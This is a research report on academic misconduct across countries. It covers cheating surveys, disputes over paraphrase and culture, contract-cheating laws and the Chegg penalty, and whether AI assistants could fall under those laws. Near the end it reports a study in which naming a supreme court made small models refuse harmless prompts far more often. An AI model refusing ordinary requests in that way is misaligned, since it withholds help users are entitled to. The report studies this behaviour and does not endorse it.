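*Academic Misconduct among Business Students* provides somewhat better evidence of a difference in norms. It compares 345 undergraduates at an American university with 164 at a university in the United Arab Emirates. Across both groups, 71% admitted to some misconduct in the past year. The students from the Middle East were significantly less likely to regard various kinds of misconduct as serious cheating. But students can consider an offence minor and still know that their university forbids it. These surveys also asked students,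 not lecturers, so they don't show that lecturers in any of the countries allow copying in exams.

### Shared work

The strongest evidence of a cultural difference concerns students who help each other. In 2004 and 2005, McCabe and colleagues surveyed 12,793 undergraduates at seven US universities and 1,317 at three private universities in Lebanon. The Lebanese universities all taught in English and followed the American model of education. In Lebanon, 80% of students admitted to at least one kind of cheating in the past year, compared with 54% in the United States. For cheating on tests and exams, the figures were 66% and 21%.

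The gap varied greatly with the kind of cheating:

| What students reported doing on a test or exam | United States | Lebanon | Lebanon ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from a student who didn't know | 11% | 22% | 2.0 |
| Used forbidden notes | 8% | 21% | 2.6 |
| Copied from a student who knew | 9% | 47% | 5.2 |
| Helped someone else cheat | 10% | 58% | 5.8 |

Lebanese students were two or three times as likely to cheat alone, but more than five times as likely to cheat together. McCabe and colleagues attribute this to collectivism, a tendency to put the group's needs and norms above the individual's. They suggest that, from a collectivist point of view, the students were "working together to navigate a difficult task", as they had been raised to do.

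Collectivism can't explain the whole gap, because Lebanese students also reported more of the cheating that helps nobody else. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge this, and think it would be almost contradictory to tell students they may share answers in an exam but not use notes. Other comparisons they review don't follow the same pattern. In one study, American business students reported more cheating than students on the same course in Hong Kong, which researchers usually class as collectivist. In another, American accounting students were more likely to cheat than British ones, although both countries are individualist.

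Another possible explanation is how much cheating students saw among their classmates. In both countries, students who had seen more cheating also reported more of their own. In Lebanon, once the researchers took this into account, it made no significant difference whether students understood the rules, expected severe penalties or thought a classmate would report them. This could mean that Lebanese students share a norm of helping each other, or that students stop taking the official rules seriously where cheating is common and visible.

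The sampling may also have exaggerated the difference. Only about 14% of the American students responded. The Lebanese students joined the survey through an online community that promoted academic integrity, and some completed it at the start of a class. The gap was smaller when McCabe and colleagues asked about other people's conduct. Among Lebanese respondents, 54% had seen someone cheat on a test several or many times, compared with 35% of American respondents. American students may therefore have been more reluctant to admit their own cheating.

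Even so, some real difference in attitudes to shared work seems likely. In an overview published by TEQSA, Australia's higher education regulator, Guy Curtis of the University of Western Australia cites several studies that link collectivism with how acceptable students think it is to work on assessments together. He also reports that classmates' cheating influences students more strongly in collectivist cultures.

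McCabe and colleagues conclude that "one size does not fit all" and urge universities in collectivist societies to review rules modelled on American ones. They suggest that a Lebanese university might develop its own honour code, and that lecturers might set harder tests on the assumption that students will work together. They also accept that a university may want to hold its students to a higher standard than the surrounding society does, provided it explains the standard and the penalties.

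This advice is for universities. Until a university changes its rules, a test it sets as individual work remains individual work, whatever students' families have taught them about helping friends. An assistant that helped Lebanese students share answers because their culture is collectivist would be making a reform that their university may have considered and rejected. If the university introduces collaborative tests, the assistant should help any student with them, including American students.

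### Paraphrase

People disagree about paraphrase too, but much of the disagreement is between people at the same university. An EU-funded project on plagiarism policies asked students to imagine an essay in which 40% of the text came from other sources, without quotation marks, references or citations. When the writer had copied the text word for word, 91% called it plagiarism, according to Inside Higher Ed. When the writer had changed some of the words, almost 40% thought it wasn't plagiarism or weren't sure. Among British students, the share who thought it wasn't plagiarism or weren't sure was 6% for the copied text and 31% for the altered text.

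So nearly a third of the British students were unsure about patchwriting or saw nothing wrong with it, even though British universities have published a lot of guidance on plagiarism. They don't seem unusual. McCabe and colleagues describe a 1996 British study in which 54% of students admitted to paraphrasing without acknowledgement, more than admitted to any other kind of cheating.

Teachers also disagreed. *Do Students Think What Teachers Think about Plagiarism?*, by Foltýnek, Rybička and Demoliou, analysed answers that the same project collected from 2,588 students and 572 teachers in 15 countries. Respondents judged six versions of the essay, which differed in whether the writer had changed some words and had given references or citations. Teachers were more likely than students to call a version plagiarism, but they too were less likely to do so when the writer had changed some words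 or added references. For every version, some teachers were unsure or thought it wasn't plagiarism. The largest number of answers came from the Czech Republic, and the analysis pools all the countries, so it can't show which countries' teachers were more lenient.

In a small American study, *The Cultural Elements of Academic Honesty* (2017), Thompson, Bagby and colleagues showed graduate students a sentence about military veterans returning to university, followed by several paraphrases. One paraphrase cited its source and changed "large numbers" to "great numbers" and a "salient issue" to "an important issue", but kept the original structure. The researchers counted it as patchwriting and therefore unacceptable.

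Among 67 students the researchers had not trained, about 21 (31%) thought the paraphrase was acceptable. Only seven of the 67 identified themselves as international students, so at least 14 or so of those who accepted it did not. None of the Asian students who took the same test after a workshop on academic honesty accepted it. The workshop group had only 17 members, all volunteers, and took no test beforehand, so the study can't show how much they learned there. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Asian students can't or won't recognise patchwriting.

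The comparison also suggests that some disagreement about paraphrase comes from a lack of teaching, but there is evidence against this. University Post, the University of Copenhagen's newspaper, reported on a study in which students with more than a day's training in academic integrity knew the rules no better than other students. Most students in the study judged an act to be either permitted or banned rather than choosing the option that the rules were unclear or depended on the context, even where that was the better answer.

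Countries may still differ in their attitudes to copying and paraphrasing texts. *Attitude to plagiarism in different European countries* (Foltýnek and Čech, 2012) found very large differences between western and post-communist countries, although the Czech Republic unexpectedly belonged with the western group. Curtis mentions the idea that students from cultures with more respect for seniority may feel uncomfortable rewording an authority's text. On present evidence, though, the main issue with paraphrase seems to be that people in many places find it unclear, rather than that countries hold opposing positions on it.

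### The dispute over Asian students

Colin Sowden (2005), writing in a journal for language teachers, gave a cultural explanation for copying by Asian students. He argued that many Chinese students, for example, come from a tradition that treats knowledge as common property and expects good students to reproduce their teachers' words. Such students might copy a passage out of respect and be surprised when a British lecturer called it theft.

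Dilin Liu (2005), who grew up in China, replied in the same journal that Chinese teachers and writers condemn plagiarism too. Chinese students memorise good passages to learn how to write, and don't conclude that they may submit them as their own. Liu thought weak English and a lack of practice in academic writing were more important causes of plagiarism. Phan Le Ha (2006) made a similar argument about Vietnam, and objected that cultural explanations stereotype overseas students.

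Maxwell, Curtis and Vardanega (2008), in *Does culture influence understanding and perceived seriousness of plagiarism?*, found no difference between local and Asian students at two Australian universities in how serious they thought plagiarism was or how well they understood it. If Sowden is right, the Asian students should have seen it as less serious. Students who understood plagiarism less well, or thought it less serious, tended to report more of it. In an earlier study, *Plagiarism among Local and Asian Students in Australia* (2006), the same researchers asked 152 Australian and 90 Asian students whether they had committed seven forms of plagiarism. According to Curtis, a co-author of both studies, the two groups' rates did not differ.

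These results count against a strong version of the cultural explanation, in which students keep the same attitude wherever they study. They are weaker evidence against a milder version, because students who choose to study in Australia may differ from those who stay at home, and may already have adapted by the time a researcher questions them. Curtis cites research in which international students had often learned local expectations within a semester.

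*Cultural values and plagiarism* (2008) fits the weaker version. The study compared 105 Malaysian, 49 Mauritian and 96 Australian business students, and concluded that national culture influenced their attitudes. The Malaysian students were generally more inclined to plagiarise, and those studying offshore were more tempted than those studying in Australia. The Malaysian students said they thought their classmates were doing it and that they had too much work. These reasons are about circumstances, and neither implies that they thought plagiarism was right.

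Curtis accepts some of Sowden's claims about education. He thinks that, in general, Chinese students who arrive straight from school may have had less exposure to citation and referencing than Australian students, and that those who have already studied at a Chinese university may have experienced more permissive attitudes to plagiarism and collusion. But he warns that applying these generalisations to individuals may unfairly stereotype them.

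He also explains why lecturers might overestimate the difference. Before universities had text-matching software, lecturers were more likely to notice a fluent copied paragraph in an essay with many language errors than in one by a native speaker. International students are still over-represented in misconduct cases. Language may be one reason some of them break the rules. Two large Australian studies of contract cheating found that having English as an additional language predicted cheating better than being an international student did.

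Students often say the rules are unclear. In *Perceptions and Practices of Academic Integrity among Chinese and Korean Students* (DeCoster, 2022), 15 students at three American universities discussed their experiences of integrity violations. Whatever their nationality, subject or university, they said that they received too little information about the rules and that standards and enforcement were inconsistent. Their complaint is plausible, given how many teachers in the European survey were themselves unsure about some kinds of copying, although people who have been involved in violations have a motive to blame unclear rules.

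On balance, Liu and Phan seem right that students in China and Vietnam generally know that copying is wrong, and Sowden seems right that what students have practised at school affects what they do when they arrive somewhere new. Sowden's point is a reason for an assistant to explain citation rules to any student who may not have learned them, but neither point is a reason to give a Chinese student more or less help than a British student on the same course.

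### Differences within countries

*Comparison of policies for Academic Integrity in Higher Education* (Glendinning, 2013) presents the results of an EU project covering all 27 countries that were EU members for most of its duration. Nearly 5,000 people from 240 universities and other organisations took part, including students, teachers, managers and officials.

Official norms differ on whether plagiarism requires intent. Glendinning found that in many countries, including Germany, Finland, Austria and Sweden, a university could bring a plagiarism case only if the student had intended to deceive. Under the University of Manchester's rules, students can plagiarise unwittingly. A student who patchwrites because nobody has taught them to paraphrase could face a misconduct case at Manchester but not at an Austrian university. The Austrian lecturer might still want the student to paraphrase properly,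 so the difference affects punishment more than it affects what an assistant should help the student write.

Glendinning also scored each country on how developed its policies and systems were, considering factors such as training, software, sanctions and transparency. The United Kingdom came first with 23.49 points out of 36, and Austria second with 19.79. These scores don't measure how honest students are or how much help lecturers allow, so a country could score highly with thorough policies that permit a great deal of collaboration.

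National scores can also be misleading. Glendinning found "great differences between institutions within each country" in how mature and effective their policies were. At many universities, individual academics set penalties without oversight, so two students at the same university might receive different treatment for the same offence.

Expectations also vary by subject. Thompson and colleagues note that a mathematics department may assume that students will work together, while a humanities department at the same university regards this as dishonest. Mathematics students can learn a lot by discussing a hard problem, whereas an essay is often meant to show how one person develops an argument, so the difference may have little to do with values.

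Rules about AI vary within countries too, as the British policies on rephrasing show. In India, *When AI becomes part of academic work, what counts as cheating?* (Basu, 2026) says the answer depends on the task, the course rules and how much of the work the student hands over. Correcting grammar is different from generating a whole essay, for example, and finding an error in code is different from submitting a program that the student can't explain.

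Ravšelj and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest international survey of students' views on ChatGPT, with answers from 23,218 students in 109 countries and territories, mostly about their experience up to early 2024. Students used ChatGPT mainly for brainstorming, summarising texts and finding research articles. They broadly agreed that AI needed regulation, and worried that it could encourage cheating and plagiarism. This is useful evidence of shared concerns, but the survey asked about perceptions and use, so it can't show whether lecturers in the same country agree with each other more than with lecturers elsewhere.

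Let q be the share of courses in a country that allow software to polish a student's wording. If an assistant has only the country to go on, its best guess is the more common rule, which will be wrong for a share of courses equal to the smaller of q and 1 − q.

Suppose that q is 60% in one country and 40% in another, and that both have the same number of courses. A survey could easily detect that difference, but an assistant that used the more common rule in each country would still be wrong about 40% of courses. If it didn't know the country, it would be wrong about 50%. Knowing the country would remove only a fifth of its errors, while reading a clear assignment brief would remove nearly all of them.

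These numbers are invented, and none of the studies measures how much of the variation in rules is between countries, between universities or between courses. McCabe and colleagues give a rough indication for students' behaviour. In their combined sample, country and four other factors, including classmates' cheating, together explained about 15% of the variation in how much cheating students reported. The rest came from other differences between students, their circumstances or measurement error.

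### Problems with asking students

Most of this evidence relies on students reporting their own misconduct. Researchers could still rank countries correctly if students everywhere concealed the same share of it, but that share may depend on culture, on how much students trust a promise of anonymity, and on whether their lecturer is in the room. In the EU project, some participants completed the questionnaire privately and others in class, perhaps with guidance from a teacher.

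A group that knows less about plagiarism can also appear more honest. If students think that changing a few words avoids plagiarism, they can sincerely report that they have never plagiarised. After a good course on citation, the same students might plagiarise less but report more. McCabe and colleagues reduced this problem by describing specific acts, such as copying a few sentences from a website without a footnote, but respondents still had to remember and recognise them.

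Translation also makes countries harder to compare. The EU project used 14 language versions of its questionnaire. Researchers tested translations with students and teachers in five countries, but even in a good translation, "plagiarism" or "collusion" may not have the same associations everywhere. Answers to the same questions can also relate to each other differently from country to country. *Cultural and psychological variables predicting academic dishonesty* describes a survey of 2,586 people in nine countries, including Pakistan, Peru and Poland. The researchers proposed one model of how distress, perfectionism, self-control and views of the self relate to dishonesty, but it fitted the data well in only six of the countries.

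The EU project received questionnaires from 633 students in Poland, five in Hungary and one in Luxembourg. Many universities were reluctant to take part, some because they had no coherent policy or feared exposure. Glendinning thinks their reluctance may have made the results look better than they should.

Experiments can avoid some of these problems. In *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, Gächter and Schulz (2016) had young people in 23 countries roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. The researchers couldn't tell whether any individual had lied, but they could compare each group's reports with what a fair die would produce. People lied more in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud.

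This supports the idea that surveys pick up some real differences in behaviour. It doesn't show that the norms of honest study differ, because the rule in the experiment was the same in every country and some groups broke it more often. If the same is true of copying in exams, a high national rate gives universities a reason to improve their enforcement or teaching, but it doesn't justify an assistant relaxing its standards.

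### What the findings mean for the four views

The universal standard works well for word-for-word copying. Nearly all the European students recognised it as plagiarism when the writer gave no source, and the critics of the cultural explanation report that teachers in China and Vietnam condemn it too. An assistant could therefore tell students everywhere that submitting a copied page as their own is dishonest. It couldn't be as confident about lightly reworded passages with a citation, because even teachers disagree about them.

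The surveys find large national differences, but most of them measure what students do or think. The view that an assistant should follow the rules of the user's country needs evidence that assessors' rules differ by country and are fairly uniform within each one. Countries differ on whether they require an intention to deceive, but that difference doesn't much help an assistant decide whether to rephrase a paragraph. Curtis points out that practices vary substantially between institutions and can change quickly, so a list of national customs would soon be out of date.

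Following the operator's rules again works better when the operator is a university than when it is a tutoring company, because a company that sells the same app in many countries would have to guess each university's rules on collaboration.

The results on paraphrase are a problem for user deference because students usually know which course they are taking and what the brief contains, but many misjudge whether a paraphrase is close enough to count as plagiarism. A student might sincerely tell an assistant that a reworded passage is fine because it has a citation. The assistant can defer to the student about the lecturer's instructions and still explain why the lecturer might see the passage as patchwriting.

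Variation within countries supports the layered view the most, because under that view the assistant follows the rule for the particular assignment. But if the lecturer is one of those who were unsure about changed words, the brief may not help, and a colleague who marks half the essays may take a different view. In that case the cautious choice, which no lecturer in these studies objected to, is to paraphrase more thoroughly, use quotation marks where the original wording matters and cite the source either way.

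If the Chengdu student's essay contains sentences that closely follow a source, the assistant could point this out in Chinese, explain what patchwriting is and show how to cite the passage, if the assignment allows that help. A student from Leeds with the same sentences should get the same explanation in English, since British students in the European survey were often unsure about such sentences too.

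## Ghostwriting and contract cheating: how common, and where illegal

British universities disagree about proofreading, but they all forbid students to submit an essay that someone else wrote, and some governments have made it a crime to sell such essays. A ban on contract cheating is therefore the best candidate for a minimum rule that an assistant could apply everywhere. It is a weaker candidate if the agreement doesn't extend to unpaid help from friends, to countries with no such law, or to AI that writes an essay for anyone who asks.

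### How many students do it

Newton (2018) reviewed 65 studies, dating back to 1978, in which 54,514 students reported on their own cheating. On average, 3.5% admitted paying someone to do their work, but in samples from 2014 onwards the figure was 15.7%. In *Essay Mills and the Case for Legislation* (2019), Britain's Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education (QAA) described the result as up to one in seven recent graduates, or potentially 31 million students worldwide.

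That total is an extrapolation from very uneven data. Draper and Newton (2017), in *A legal approach to tackling contract cheating*, noted that most studies were fairly small and their results ranged from zero to over 20%. The increase since 2014 could mean that more students were paying for essays, that more were willing to admit it, or that the newer surveys took place where the practice was more common.

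A large Australian survey used a broader definition of contract cheating but found less of it. Bretag and colleagues (2019) asked 14,086 students at eight universities whether they had obtained an assignment to submit as their own, given or received help in an exam, sat an exam for someone else or had someone sit theirs. About 6% had done at least one of these things, with or without payment.

According to Goodman's summary in the newsletter Campus Morning Mail, Bretag found that cheating was associated with weak English or speaking it as a second language, seeing many opportunities to cheat, and dissatisfaction with the teaching. A single survey can't show whether dissatisfaction leads students to cheat or whether students who cheat blame the teaching afterwards. The language finding is easier to explain, since a student who understands the subject but can't write about it fluently has more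 to gain from a ghostwriter.

Draper and Newton cite early results from a large Australian project in which students were more likely to outsource assignments to friends or family than to companies. Universities catch few of the students who do pay. Bought assignments usually pass, and a marker's suspicion is rarely enough to prove who wrote the work.

### What AI has changed

Chopra (2026) reported in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* that chatbots let students generate credible answers to almost any written assignment within seconds. Chatbots therefore compete directly with companies that charge for answers, such as Chegg, a US company whose subscribers could send questions to human experts. According to Lenehan (2026), the judge in *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Chegg, Inc*, Chegg's subscriber numbers fell from about 8.1 million in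 2022 to 2.87 million in 2025, and its annual revenue fell from US$729 million to US$330 million.

Lenehan gives no cause for the decline. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so competition from chatbots is a likely explanation. But Chegg also sold legitimate study help, so its sales are a poor measure of cheating. *ChatGPT Completely Nukes Kenya's College Essay Writing Gig Economy* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative US blog, reported that AI had devastated a trade once worth between $240 million and $960 million a year. The top of that range is four times the bottom, so the estimate is little more than a guess.

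Falling sales don't mean students are doing more of their own work. A student who switches from a Kenyan ghostwriter to a chatbot is no longer counted in surveys that ask about paying someone, but still submits an essay they didn't write. Universities disagree about whether to call this contract cheating.

The closest thing to a newer figure is the survey estimate that roughly one in ten US undergraduates who use AI have knowingly submitted AI text that might not be allowed. That estimate could count students who submitted a single AI-written paragraph as well as those who submitted a whole essay, so comparing it with Newton's 15.7% wouldn't show whether ghostwriting has grown.

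### What the laws cover

In the 1970s, companies sold ready-made term papers on American campuses, and several states responded with laws against the practice. *AI providers as criminal essay mills* (Gaumann and Veale, 2024) counted 17 states with such a law. New Zealand created an offence in 2011. Ireland did so in 2019 by amending its *Qualifications and Quality Assurance (Education and Training) Act 2012*, followed by Australia in 2020 and England in the *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022*.

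| Place | Who can commit the offence | Intent or knowledge | Does the assessor's permission matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Anyone who provides cheating services, advertises them or publishes the adverts | Providers must intend to give an unfair advantage | Not in the definition |
| Ireland | The same three groups | Needed for supplying an assignment, but not for doing it in the student's place or giving answers during an exam | Yes, the offence covers only unauthorised help |
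| Australia | Providers, arrangers and advertisers | No need to know that the work was for assessment | Indirectly, since the task must be one that students have to do personally |
| England | Businesses that provide or arrange the service, and anyone who advertises it | Not needed, but providers can prove that they couldn't have known | Yes, the definition leaves out permitted help |
| US states | Mainly sellers, and in some states advertisers | Often knowledge that the student will submit the work | Not in California or Maryland, where the test is what the seller knew |

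The last column matters most for an AI assistant. In Ireland, doing part of a student's assignment for them is an offence only if the person who set it hasn't authorised this. In England, work still counts as the student's own if the student had only "permitted assistance". Under both laws, as in the layered view, assessors decide much of what counts as cheating. A company that sells the same rewrite to two students in Manchester could therefore break the law with one sale but not the other, if the students' assessors permit different kinds of help.

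The Australian definition covers work that makes up a substantial part of a task students must do personally. *Deterring academic cheating services*, from IPEd, Australia's institute for professional editors, quotes an official example in which a university allows editing and a doctoral student pays an editor to fix formatting, typing errors and grammar. The editor commits no offence, because the corrections aren't a substantial part of the task. On that reasoning, the editor would probably commit no offence even if the university banned editing, although the student would be breaking the university's rules.

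The laws also differ on unpaid help. A friend who writes a student's essay as a favour does not commit England's main offence, which applies only in commercial circumstances, but could be committing an offence in Ireland. Austria's 2021 law covers both paid and unpaid ghostwriting, but does not apply to private universities, universities of applied sciences or teacher training colleges.

Most of these laws leave it to universities to discipline students. In England, a student doesn't commit the offence merely by using a cheating service. QAA had argued that prosecuting thousands of students would serve no public interest, since universities can already expel them.

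China puts more of the risk on the student. Under education ministry rules in force since 2013, a student who buys a thesis or has someone else write it can lose the degree and can't apply for another for at least three years. A student who writes a thesis for someone else can face expulsion. China's Degree Law, in force since January 2025, also makes ghostwriting a ground for withdrawing a degree. These penalties are mostly administrative, but if one person sits certain national exams for another, both commit a crime.

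Selling essays is not an offence in Canada. According to Gaumann and Veale, proposals to make it one go back about 50 years, but none became law. Canadian universities still punish students who submit work they bought.

### The case for strict liability

Prosecutors in New Zealand must prove that an essay seller intended to give a student an unfair advantage. Essay companies make this difficult by telling customers not to submit what they buy. UK Essays, for example, described its essays as model answers that students shouldn't submit directly. Gaumann and Veale cite a 2017 study that found similar terms on all 26 essay websites it sampled.

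Draper and Newton didn't find these disclaimers credible. The same companies let customers choose a grade and a referencing style, and guaranteed plagiarism-free essays. A customer who only wanted an example to learn from would have little use for that guarantee. But a court may need more than an implausible disclaimer to find criminal intent.

They therefore proposed strict liability, under which a prosecutor doesn't have to prove intent. They compared this to driving without insurance, which is an offence even if the driver forgot to renew the policy. The prosecutor would have to show that a company had sold work that no one could reasonably consider the student's own. The company could still avoid conviction by proving that it didn't know, and couldn't with reasonable diligence have known, that a student might use the work to cheat. A standard disclaimer wouldn't be enough on its own.

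This departs significantly from the usual principle that a crime requires a guilty mind. Draper and Newton justify it by the public interest in having doctors, engineers and lawyers who earned their own qualifications. That argument is convincing for a company that sells medical students their coursework, but less so for a tutor who helps too much with one paragraph. Baroness Goldie had already raised a similar worry in 2017, when she opposed a New Zealand-style law on behalf of the British government. She noted that a student who can afford a tutor has an advantage that others lack, and said it wasn't clear where the law would draw the line.

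Draper and Newton proposed the condition that no one could reasonably consider the work the student's own. This protects ordinary tutoring, but people who disagree about whether rewriting is acceptable will also disagree about when a rewritten essay stops being the student's.

They also accepted that a law against sellers wouldn't remove students' reasons for buying, such as poor time management or the wish for a better grade. It would also be hard to tell whether the law had worked. If fewer students admitted to buying essays afterwards, they might only have become more careful about what they told researchers.

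The QAA endorsed the proposal in 2019, and England's 2022 law follows it closely, including the diligence defence and the rule on disclaimers. The law doesn't include Draper and Newton's plan for prosecuting companies abroad, which they modelled on the UK's Bribery Act.

### Enforcement and the Chegg case

New Zealand's law appears to have led to one case by the time Gaumann and Veale wrote, involving Assignments4U, a company that had received more than NZ$1.1 million over five years. The maximum fine was NZ$10,000, which such a company could treat as a running cost. The case ended in 2014 with a court order to seize property, without a conviction.

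Gaumann and Veale found no prosecutions in England either. The police and the Crown Prosecution Service are responsible for enforcing the law there, and they have less reason to pursue essay companies than an education regulator would. In Ireland, the state agency for qualifications can bring prosecutions itself, according to eolas Magazine's *Clamping down on academic cheating in Ireland*. The maximum penalty is a €100,000 fine and five years in prison.

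Australia has done the most against contract cheating. Its higher education regulator, TEQSA, has a budget for this work and an agreement with internet providers that lets it block websites without going to court. In 2022 it blocked 40 sites that together received about half a million visits a month. NZQA's *Aide Memoire Academic Cheating CR23077*, a briefing from New Zealand's qualifications authority, mentions 2,064 websites that TEQSA suspected of offering essays. Most of these stayed online, but TEQSA blocked the ones with the most traffic.

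Gaumann and Veale report that an Australian court ordered internet providers to block an essay mill in October 2021. The first penalties for breaking the law came in March 2026, according to TEQSA's *Chegg penalised for contravening academic cheating laws*. TEQSA had accused Chegg of five contraventions, and Chegg admitted three, all involving students at Monash University in 2021 and 2022. One student uploaded an engineering assignment, received a handwritten solution from a Chegg expert and submitted work that contained the same errors. Another uploaded screenshots of a database exam and got answers the same day. In the third case, someone else uploaded a programming task and the student found the solution on Chegg's website. Chegg had still broken the law, because TEQSA didn't need to prove that it had provided the service to a particular student.

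Chegg had rules against all of this. Subscribers had to accept its terms of use and an honour code, and Chegg trained its experts to look for words such as "exam" and "quiz". There was no evidence that the contraventions were deliberate or that senior managers knew about them. Lenehan nevertheless imposed an A$500,000 penalty, plus A$150,000 in costs. Since Chegg had admitted the contraventions and agreed to the penalty, the court didn't hear full argument about how far the law extends.

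### Could a general AI assistant break these laws?

An AI company that advertises finished essays to students looks much like an essay mill. A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a harder case, because writing essays is only one of thousands of things it can do. Gaumann and Veale compared general assistants with the elements of the various contract cheating offences.

| Element of the offence | Does a general assistant meet it? |
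|---|---|
| Completing all or part of an assignment | Yes in England and Australia if it does enough of the work. In states such as New York and Texas, it would have to produce a whole paper |
| Acting commercially | Yes if users pay, and probably even if they don't, because free versions also serve the company's business |
| Providing material that isn't already public | Probably, since anyone can use a free chatbot but each answer is new |
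| Knowing that a student will submit the work | Possibly, but this is hard to prove. It matters in Austria and several US states |
| Intending to give an unfair advantage | Probably not, which protects the company in New Zealand and under part of the Irish law |

They concluded that general AI companies are most exposed in England and Australia, where a prosecutor doesn't have to prove intent. They seem right about the definitions, but may overstate the risk in England, which allows a diligence defence. An essay mill would struggle to prove that it couldn't have known what its customers were doing, but an AI company asked only for an essay on the First World War has a much better case, because teachers and novelists make that request too.

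The defence gets weaker as the user reveals more. Suppose the student from Chengdu asks the Singapore company's app for a rewrite and mentions that the essay is AI Prohibited. The company would then struggle to argue that it couldn't have known, although it might argue that telling a chatbot isn't the same as telling the company. Even if the student doesn't mention the rule, a court might think that reasonable diligence includes asking. A company that sells a tutoring app to students therefore has both a legal and an ethical reason to have the assistant ask what the brief allows.

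That still wouldn't make every forbidden correction a crime. If the assistant fixed a few commas in the AI Prohibited essay, the student would break the lecturer's rule, but the essay would still reasonably count as the student's own work. A complete rewrite comes closer to being an offence. The English offence must also take place in England or Wales, so it might not cover a company in Singapore.

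Whether Australia's law covers AI companies may depend largely on how courts read the word "work". The definition covers providing or undertaking "work" for students, which Lenehan took to mean the intellectual labour that a person performs. Chegg's experts clearly performed such labour, but an AI company could argue that no person laboured over its model's answers. However, Lenehan chose this reading partly because a narrow focus on the finished product would weaken the law, so another judge might be reluctant to use it to exempt AI. The judgment doesn't discuss AI, and all the conduct in the case predates ChatGPT.

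The Irish law may be a greater risk than Gaumann and Veale suggest. They think the part without an intent requirement is aimed at people who impersonate students in exams, and so probably excludes AI. But that part also covers giving a student unauthorised answers during an exam, which an assistant seems to do if it answers a photographed question during a university exam. An Irish court might still require some proof of a guilty mind because the penalties are so severe.

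#### Disclaimers and adverts

Both OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit academic cheating in their usage policies. Where a prosecutor must prove intent, these policies help the companies because they are evidence that the companies didn't want students to cheat. In England, a standard term alone doesn't establish the diligence defence. In Australia, Chegg's terms and honour code didn't prevent a penalty. A provider would be safer if it could show that its model acts on the policy, for example by declining to write an essay for a student who has said that the lecturer forbids it.

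Advertising a cheating service is a separate offence in England, and it has no diligence defence. Gaumann and Veale argue that if a general assistant counts as a cheating service, advertising it is illegal however the advert describes it. The English law seems narrower, because the advert itself must offer a service that completes students' assignments or present someone as able to provide one. An advert that shows a chatbot explaining algebra probably does neither.

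In 2023 a Singapore company called BrainstormGPT advertised an essay in 20 minutes, although its website offered tools for summarising meetings. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) reported that both large technology companies and start-ups were using social media to promote tools that help students trick teachers and AI detectors.

No court appears to have applied any of these laws to a general AI assistant. The official text of the English definition, which incorporates changes up to September 2026, doesn't mention AI. Gaumann and Veale doubt that governments would treat AI companies as criminals while competing for their investment. They propose exempting general assistants if their providers take certain precautions, such as marking AI text so software can recognise it, or keeping answers to known exam questions for a time so universities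 can check submissions against them. The second precaution would also mean storing the conversations of students who had done nothing wrong.

### An academic rule and a criminal offence

The evidence suggests that academic rules against submitting bought work are nearly universal, but selling it is not a crime everywhere. Before 2022, according to QAA, staff at English universities had to explain to students that essay services were legal even though the universities prohibited them. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat the absence of a law against selling essays as permission to write them. If a student in Toronto asks for an essay to submit as their own and admits that the lecturer forbids this, the assistant has the same reason to refuse as it would in Manchester.

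The similarity between the laws is weaker evidence of agreement than it would be if they had been drafted independently. Ireland modelled its offence on New Zealand's, and Draper and Newton based the proposal that England largely adopted on the New Zealand text. China's thesis rules are more useful evidence because they come from a different legal tradition and still treat ghostwriting as grounds for revoking a degree.

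Sellers' behaviour also suggests that the academic rule against ghostwriting is widely known. One AI service that Gaumann and Veale examined offered a refund if detection software flagged its text. Students would not need that guarantee if their lecturers accepted ghostwritten essays.

The agreement covers less than the term "contract cheating" does. It is strongest when someone else produces the whole assignment and the student hides this, and much weaker for a friend's unpaid help, a professional edit or a rewritten draft. In those cases, even the criminal laws of England and Ireland refer to what the assessor allowed.

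## Can an assistant tell which rules apply?

To follow the layered view, an assistant has to infer the assessor's rule from the information it has, which might include a pasted assignment brief, the name of a university, the operator's instructions, a memory of earlier chats, the language of the message or the user's location.

A model that has the rule can still misread it, or recognise that a request breaks it and help anyway. Researchers have tested for both failures, though mostly outside coursework.

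### The assignment brief

The brief is the best evidence because it comes from the assessor and concerns this particular assignment. If the student from Chengdu pastes in a brief marked AI Prohibited, the assistant has nearly everything it needs. But the assistant can't tell whether a brief is genuine or complete. A student might paste only the essay question, perhaps because the paragraph about AI didn't seem relevant. A brief might also name a category without defining it, and "AI Minimal" means little without the University of Manchester's policy.

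*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply written rules they have not seen before. It contains 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. Each conversation comes with three versions of a policy, with about 20 rules per version, and the model has to list exactly the rules that the conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others or applied only under certain conditions, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts that the model had to learn from the text.

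These numbers probably make models look worse at reading briefs than they are. Missing one rule out of 20 counts as a failure, whereas a brief may contain only two or three rules about AI. The policies in the test also concern safety, not coursework. But the lower scores for exceptions and unfamiliar concepts are relevant, because integrity rules have both. A language teacher might allow AI to correct grammar in every section except the one that tests grammar, and universities invent their own names for AI categories. Zhang and colleagues found that models did better when the policy had a clearer structure, so lecturers could make a brief easier for an assistant to follow by listing what AI may and may not do.

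### A named university

If the student names a university but doesn't paste the assignment brief, an assistant with web search can look up the general regulations. For an essay at the University of Manchester, it would find the proofreading rules but not the AI category.

Sometimes there may be no policy to find. *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (2026) surveyed 116 undergraduates in several countries, and 53.4% said their institution had a formal policy on AI in coursework. Some of the others may have had a policy they didn't know about, but they couldn't have told an assistant about it.

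Mentioning an institution can also change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the institution's rules. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) gave small models prompts that look harmful but aren't, with and without an opening text about a supreme court. With the court text, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on prompts about violence rose from 15% to 40% in French and from 13% to 54% in German. Another model, Qwen 3, refused almost nothing in either condition. Naming a university may not have the same effect, and larger models may behave differently, but a company that adds a university's name to its instructions should check that the assistant doesn't start refusing ordinary requests.

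### Operator instructions and memory

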